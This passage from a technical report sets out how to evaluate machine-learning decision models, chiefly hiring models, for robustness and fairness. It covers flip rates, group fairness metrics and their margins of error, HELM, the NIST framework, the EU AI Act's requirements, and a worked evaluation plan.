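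Sensitivity to style could also lead to discrimination between groups. In MedPerturb, colourful language flipped the smaller model's answers about managing at home 17 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. If members of one group tend to write more expressively than others, writing style would be a proxy for group membership that swapping "he" and "she" doesn't test. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) describes arbitrariness as even more of a problem when it disproportionately affects underrepresented groups. It also raises the concern that outcomes could become more uniform. A person whom one employer rejects arbitrarily can apply elsewhere, but if every employer uses the same model, the same quirk could exclude that person everywhere.

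*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) finds that disagreement between models can be much milder than worst-case analysis suggests, because many different models may make mostly the same predictions. Arbitrary scores may also do less harm if a person makes the final decision, though researchers have rarely tested this, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). The paper describes a field experiment in college admissions that randomly assigns each reviewer scores from one of two equally accurate models, so any effect on the decisions must come from the choice of model.

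Reducing arbitrariness requires different methods from reducing bias. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran a medical model five times on each case and used the majority answer, which lowered disagreement between repeated decisions from 8.7% to 5.3%. Always choosing a model's most likely answer can remove most of the randomness, but the answer may still depend on irrelevant wording, and this method can magnify a small bias, as a hiring threshold can. Majority voting barely helps when a model is almost evenly split. For such cases, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* supports combining several models and making no prediction when they disagree, which reduced conflicting predictions and improved accuracy.

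## What an evaluation must include to assess robustness and fairness

No single test can establish that a model is robust and fair, because those words cover several separate claims. Each claim needs its own data and depends on a judgement that somebody has to make:

| Claim | What it asserts | Data needed | Judgement someone must make | Metric | What a good score doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
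| Robustness to perturbation | Decisions stay the same under stated changes to the input | Inputs and a working copy of the model | Which changes shouldn't matter, and how large they can be | Flip rate, or loss of accuracy | That the decisions are right, or that groups get equal treatment |
| Robustness to shifted data | Performance holds up in other populations | Inputs and true outcomes from each population | Which populations matter | Change in error rate or loss | That performance will hold up anywhere else |
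| Demographic parity | Groups have equal selection rates | Decisions and groups | Which groups to compare, and whether equal rates are the right goal | Gap in selection rates | That the model picks the right people within each group |
| Equalized odds | Groups have equal true and false positive rates | Decisions, groups and true outcomes | Which groups to compare, and what counts as the true outcome | Gaps in both rates | That the outcome labels are unbiased |
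| Calibration across groups | A score means the same chance of the outcome in every group | Scores, groups and true outcomes | The same as for equalized odds | Gap in outcomes among people with the same score | That error rates are equal |
| Individual fairness | Similar people get similar predictions | Records and predictions for many people | Which similarity metric to use | Share of pairs that break the limit | That the metric is fair, or that anyone's prediction is right |
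| Counterfactual fairness | A person would get the same prediction as a member of another group | Records, groups and a causal model | Which causal model to believe, and which attributes to protect | Change in the prediction after recomputing everything that membership causes | That the causal model is correct |

### Perturbations, groups and outcomes

A robustness claim needs a list of the perturbations and the strength of each, such as the share of characters changed by typos. If the perturbations are demographic swaps in a language model's prompts, the list should also include matched paraphrases.

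The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of perturbation. Engineers often measure robustness by how much accuracy falls on altered inputs. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that a model may therefore look more robust under some accuracy metrics than others. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants are qualified, and a model accepts 30 of them along with 10 unqualified people. If typos in the applications make it reject everyone, its accuracy falls only from 97% to 95%, but its true positive rate falls from 60% to zero.

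The group criteria require knowing who belongs to which group. Asking people is the best method, but some will decline to answer, and an auditor might try to infer their groups from names or addresses. If the groups are the same size and the guess is wrong for 10% of people in each, regardless of what the model decided about them, the measured gap in selection rates will be only 80% of the true gap.

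Errors related to the model's decisions can exaggerate the gap instead. The address rule, which accepts everyone from the north of the city, selects 80% of Group A and 20% of Group B, a gap of 60 points. An auditor who assumed all northerners belong to Group A and all southerners to Group B would measure a gap of 100 points. An auditor who uses inferred groups should therefore measure the error rate on people who have stated their group, and avoid inferring groups from features the model uses.

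Outcome labels can be biased too. Suppose half of the applicants in each group are qualified, and a model accepts 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants in both groups. The assessors who supply the outcome labels wrongly label one in five of Group B's qualified applicants as unqualified, regardless of the model's decision. The model's false positive rate for Group B then appears to be 30% instead of 20%, because some of the applicants it seems to have wrongly accepted are actually qualified. A developer who tried to close this gap would probably make the model reject more applicants from Group B.

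A model that copied the assessors exactly would appear to make no errors in either group, although it would reject a fifth of Group B's qualified applicants. A second team of assessors could rate some of the same applications as a check, but this won't help if both teams have the same prejudice.

The people in the test data should also resemble the people the model will be used to assess. For example, an employer has job performance records only for the applicants it hired. The model's error rates among those hires may differ from its error rates among all applicants, and the difference may be larger for one group than for another.

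### How precisely can an auditor measure a gap?

A gap between two groups in a sample is only an estimate of the gap in the population. For two rates p_A and p_B, measured on n_A and n_B people, the usual 95% margin of error is

Margin = 1.96 × √( p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B )

With 1,000 people per group and rates near 50%, this is 1.96 × √(0.00025 + 0.00025), or about 4.4 percentage points either way. A measured gap of 3 points would therefore be consistent with no gap at all or with a gap of 7 points. The margin depends heavily on the size of the smaller group:

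| People in Group A | People in Group B | Margin for rates near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 13.9 points |
| 1,900 | 100 | 10.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.4 points |
| 19,200 | 19,200 | 1.0 point |

Equalized odds usually needs a larger sample, because each of its rates is calculated from only part of a group. The hiring model from the start of this report had a true positive rate of 80% in both groups, but only 60 of the 100 applicants in Group A and 30 of the 100 in Group B were qualified. The margin of error on the gap between those rates is 17.5 points, which is too wide to show that the model treats qualified people in both groups alike. With 1,000 applicants per group, the margin would be 5.5 points.

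Flip rates are much more precise, because the tester compares each application with an altered copy of itself. With 2,000 applications and a flip rate of 5%, the margin of error is about one percentage point. Paired tests are therefore good at detecting a small direct effect of changing a name, but they don't make the estimate of the gap between real groups more precise.

Testing many groups on many criteria will also produce false alarms. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons where no real gaps exist, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. A gap that isn't significant could still be large. To claim that a gap is smaller than 10 points, an auditor needs the whole confidence interval for the gap to lie between −10 and 10 points.

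### When fairness metrics disagree

Evaluations can also reach opposite conclusions depending on which fairness criterion they report. Nolte and colleagues mention research on "fairness hacking", in which developers choose the metric that makes their model look best.

In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, Alsayed (2026) tries to measure how much fairness metrics conflict. Alsayed tests two face recognition models on photographs from a public dataset, divides the people into four groups by the first letter of their names, and compares the groups' accuracy, false positive rates and false negative rates. A "Fairness Disagreement Index" combines differences in the metrics' values with differences in how they rank the groups, and zero means perfect agreement. The index was between 1.10 and 1.14 for one model and 0.99 and 1.05 for the other, which Alsayed interprets as substantial disagreement.

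The study's table of results suggests otherwise. Group A has the highest accuracy and the lowest rates of both types of error, Group D is the worst on all three measures, and the other two groups rank in the same order on each. The index may be high because a high value is good for accuracy but bad for error rates, and the printed formula doesn't correct for this. The formula gives about 0.91 for the figures in the table. Replacing accuracy with the share of wrong answers, which is the same information, reduces the result to about 0.02.

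The figures also can't all be right. With a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 3%, Group A's accuracy must be between 95% and 97%, but the table gives 90%.

Alsayed's recommendation not to rely on a single metric is still sound, because the standard criteria provably conflict when base rates differ. An evaluator should choose a main criterion before seeing the results, justify the choice, and report the other criteria as well. Averaging the criteria would hide the conflict, because a model with gaps of 0 and 30 points on two criteria would get the same average as one with gaps of 15 points on both.

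### Robustness by group, and fairness after a change

Separate scores for robustness and fairness can miss a model that becomes unfair only when its inputs change. A full evaluation therefore needs two joint measures:

- robustness reported separately for each group
- the fairness criteria recalculated after a perturbation or a change in the data

In the typo test from the start of this report, suppose all ten flips affect qualified Group B applicants whom the model had accepted. The flip rate is then 0% for Group A and 10% for Group B. For the model that satisfied equalized odds, the true positive rate stays at 80% for Group A but falls from 80% to 47% for Group B. Neither the overall flip rate nor the fairness results on clean applications would have revealed this gap.

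Flip rates by group aren't enough, because they don't show the direction of the flips. Suppose instead that typos turn five rejections of qualified people in Group A into acceptances, and five acceptances of qualified people in Group B into rejections. Both groups have a flip rate of 5%, but their true positive rates are now 88% and 63%. Recalculating the fairness criteria on the inputs with typos would reveal this gap.

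Recalculated fairness criteria can also miss problems. If typos change as many decisions from positive to negative as from negative to positive within a group, the group's rates may stay the same even though many members get a different decision. If this happens in one group but not the other, that is an inequality the recalculated criteria do not detect. Measures like those in *GF-Score* can summarise such differences when there are many groups.

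Changes to the whole dataset can also make a fairness method fail after it worked in testing. Monjezi and colleagues looked for such failures in the datasets they generated from causal graphs. They discarded generated records that were too far from the real ones, then searched for pairs of similar datasets on which a method had clearly different effects on the gap in true positive rates.

One study tested two methods that adjust a trained model's decisions, using three types of model on each of five datasets. Threshold Optimizer, which sets a different threshold for each group, was stable in 5 of the 15 cases, and Calibrated Equalized Odds was stable in only 2. For logistic regression on the Adult income data, Threshold Optimizer reduced the fairness gap by 0.10 on one generated dataset and increased it by 0.27 on another.

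These results don't show how often the methods would fail, because the researchers searched for the worst cases and counted a method as unstable if they found one bad pair of datasets. When they tested feature-selection methods on the original data instead, the gap varied much less. They conclude that ordinary testing underestimates the problem, but their generated datasets might exaggerate it, since they built them from simplified linear relationships. The study is still a good reason to retest a fairness method on new data.

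### HELM, NIST and the EU AI Act

Existing frameworks generally list robustness and fairness separately, but they sometimes measure them in similar ways. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmark usually called HELM, measures fairness much as it measures robustness, by altering existing test questions and checking how the model's performance changes. For fairness, some of the alterations rewrite Standard American English as African American English, and others replace words associated with a race or gender.

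HELM calls this "counterfactual fairness", but it's much narrower than Kusner and colleagues' definition because it changes only certain words. HELM acknowledges that because the altered questions all start from one group's data, they can't reveal unfairness caused by more complex differences between groups' real data.

HELM therefore has a second fairness measure, which compares accuracy on text by or about different groups, such as speakers of different genders or nationalities. This measure needs data with group labels, which most of HELM's tests don't have. Readers should check which measure a good HELM fairness score comes from. A good score on the altered questions shows that the model remains accurate after certain changes in wording, which is a form of robustness.

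The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) places robustness under the heading "valid and reliable" and lists fairness as a separate characteristic of trustworthy AI. It recommends evaluating and documenting both, but leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to each organisation. It also warns that reducing harmful bias doesn't necessarily make a system fair.

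The European Union's AI Act is binding, and it covers many hiring models. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, software that sorts CVs for recruitment counts as high-risk. The Act deals with bias and robustness mainly in two different articles:

| | Article 10 | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Data for training, validation and testing | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
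| Main requirement | Examine the data for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them | Make the system "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and resilient to attacks |
| Where the two subjects meet | Data should have suitable statistical properties for the groups the system will be used on | Systems that keep learning must limit the risk that biased outputs become future inputs |

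As of July 2026, Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires data to be "sufficiently representative" but doesn't name a fairness criterion (European Commission, *Article 10*). Article 15 sets no minimum level of robustness (European Commission, *Article 15*). Nolte and colleagues match Article 15's robustness requirement to what engineers call noise and distribution shift, and its cybersecurity requirement to deliberate attacks. They also note that the Act's documentation rules call for accuracy figures for specific groups, which are some of the evidence needed to compare error rates.

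Checking for bias can require data on race, religion or health, whose use EU law normally restricts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added Article 4a to the AI Act in July 2026. The article lets developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. They must control access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if its retention period ends. The article also extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems.

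Under this rule, the choice between robustness and fairness measures can affect whether a developer may legally collect data on applicants' ethnicity. A developer can swap the names on synthetic résumés without knowing any real applicant's ethnicity. If that test were enough to detect bias, the developer might have no legal basis for collecting the data needed to compare ethnic groups. But name swaps can't reveal a gap that comes from addresses or schools, so the developer has a good argument that the group data is necessary.

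The requirements for hiring systems don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they take effect on 2 December 2027, along with those for other uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices follow on 2 August 2028. The EU postponed the original dates partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026 it had published only one of them, on quality management.

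A separate standard, on testing for bias under Article 10, will affect what counts as fair in practice. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, reports that a draft opened for public comment in October 2026. Companies that follow an approved standard are legally presumed to comply with the Act, so a standard that accepted attribute flips as sufficient evidence could let models like the address rule pass.

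Regulators can already act on evidence of unequal outcomes. Napolitano describes a Dutch ruling in February 2025 that Facebook's delivery of job adverts was discriminatory, and a similar French decision that October. Both followed an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, which found a large gender gap in who saw the adverts by comparing groups rather than by running a perturbation test.

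### An evaluation plan for one hiring model

Suppose a company wants to use a model to shortlist applicants for forklift jobs. It receives about 100 applications a week from Group A and 100 from Group B, and it expects about 60% and 30% of them to be qualified. It could evaluate the model in this order:

1. **Decide what counts as fair.** The company agrees that the model may consider the forklift licence but not the applicant's address. It makes equalized odds the main criterion, because it wants qualified people to have the same chance in both groups, and sets a limit of 10 points for either gap. It also investigates why fewer people in Group B have a licence, since equalized odds can't show whether access to the licence is fair.

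2. **Screen the model with sensitivity tests.** Before paying anyone to judge applications, the company swaps names and addresses, adds a stated number of typos, and paraphrases the text. It records the size and direction of each change. If a name from Group B consistently lowers scores, or the address affects decisions, the developers should fix the model before going further. A good result only means that the model is ready for the next step.

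3. **Collect a large enough sample.** To measure a gap in true positive rates to within about 5 points, the company needs roughly 490 qualified people from each group, if the rates are near 80%. That means about 820 applicants from Group A and 1,640 from Group B, or just over 16 weeks of applications. It asks applicants to state their group on a separate form, which neither the model nor the assessors see, and reports how many decline.

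4. **Find out who is qualified.** Trained assessors judge every application in the sample, including those the model rejects, without seeing names, addresses or the model's scores. A second assessor judges a few hundred of them again. If the assessors disagree more often about one group, the labels for that group are less reliable. The company can later compare the judgements with the job performance of people it hires, though this won't cover anyone it turned away.

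5. **Compare the groups.** The company calculates both gaps for equalized odds with their margins of error, and reports selection rates and calibration too. With a margin of 5 points, a measured gap of 3 points would meet the limit, because the true gap is probably below 8. A measured gap of 7 points wouldn't, because the true gap could be as large as 12.

6. **Test robustness and fairness together.** The company repeats the typo and paraphrase tests, reports flip rates for each group, and recalculates the gaps. It then does the same with applications from another city or an earlier year, if it can get reliable outcomes for them. The results should describe how those applicants differ, since a model that holds up in one new city may still fail in another.

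7. **Locate the features responsible for any gap.** Sensitivity tests are useful again here. Suppose the gap in true positive rates is 12 points, but falls to 4 when the company gives every applicant the same address. The model must still be using addresses in some way that the screening missed, perhaps in combination with another feature. Gradients can help find candidates when there are hundreds of features, but the company should confirm each one by changing it and recalculating the gap. After the developers change the model, the company repeats the evaluation on new applications, because a fix could work only on the sample that revealed the problem.

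8. **Monitor the model after deployment.** The company can track flip rates and average sensitivity every week, without waiting to find out who was qualified. A sudden rise could mean that applicants have started writing differently or that an update has changed the model, and it would be a good reason to repeat the group comparison early. But a stable sensitivity score isn't a reason to skip that comparison, because the gap between groups can grow while sensitivity stays the same.

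Weekly group comparisons would be too noisy to be much use. With 100 people per group each week, the margin of error on a gap in selection rates is about 14 percentage points. After 13 weeks it would be about 4 points, so a quarterly comparison makes more sense. Checking equalized odds also requires new judgements about who is qualified, so the company should keep sending assessors a random sample of applications, including some that the model rejected.

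This sample also protects against feedback loops if the company retrains the model. *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide to the AI Act's requirements, gives the example of a hiring system that is biased against a group and later learns from its own decisions, which strengthens the bias. The flip rate might not change as this happens. The company could still notice the problem from the assessors' judgements, because they cover qualified people whom the model turned down.
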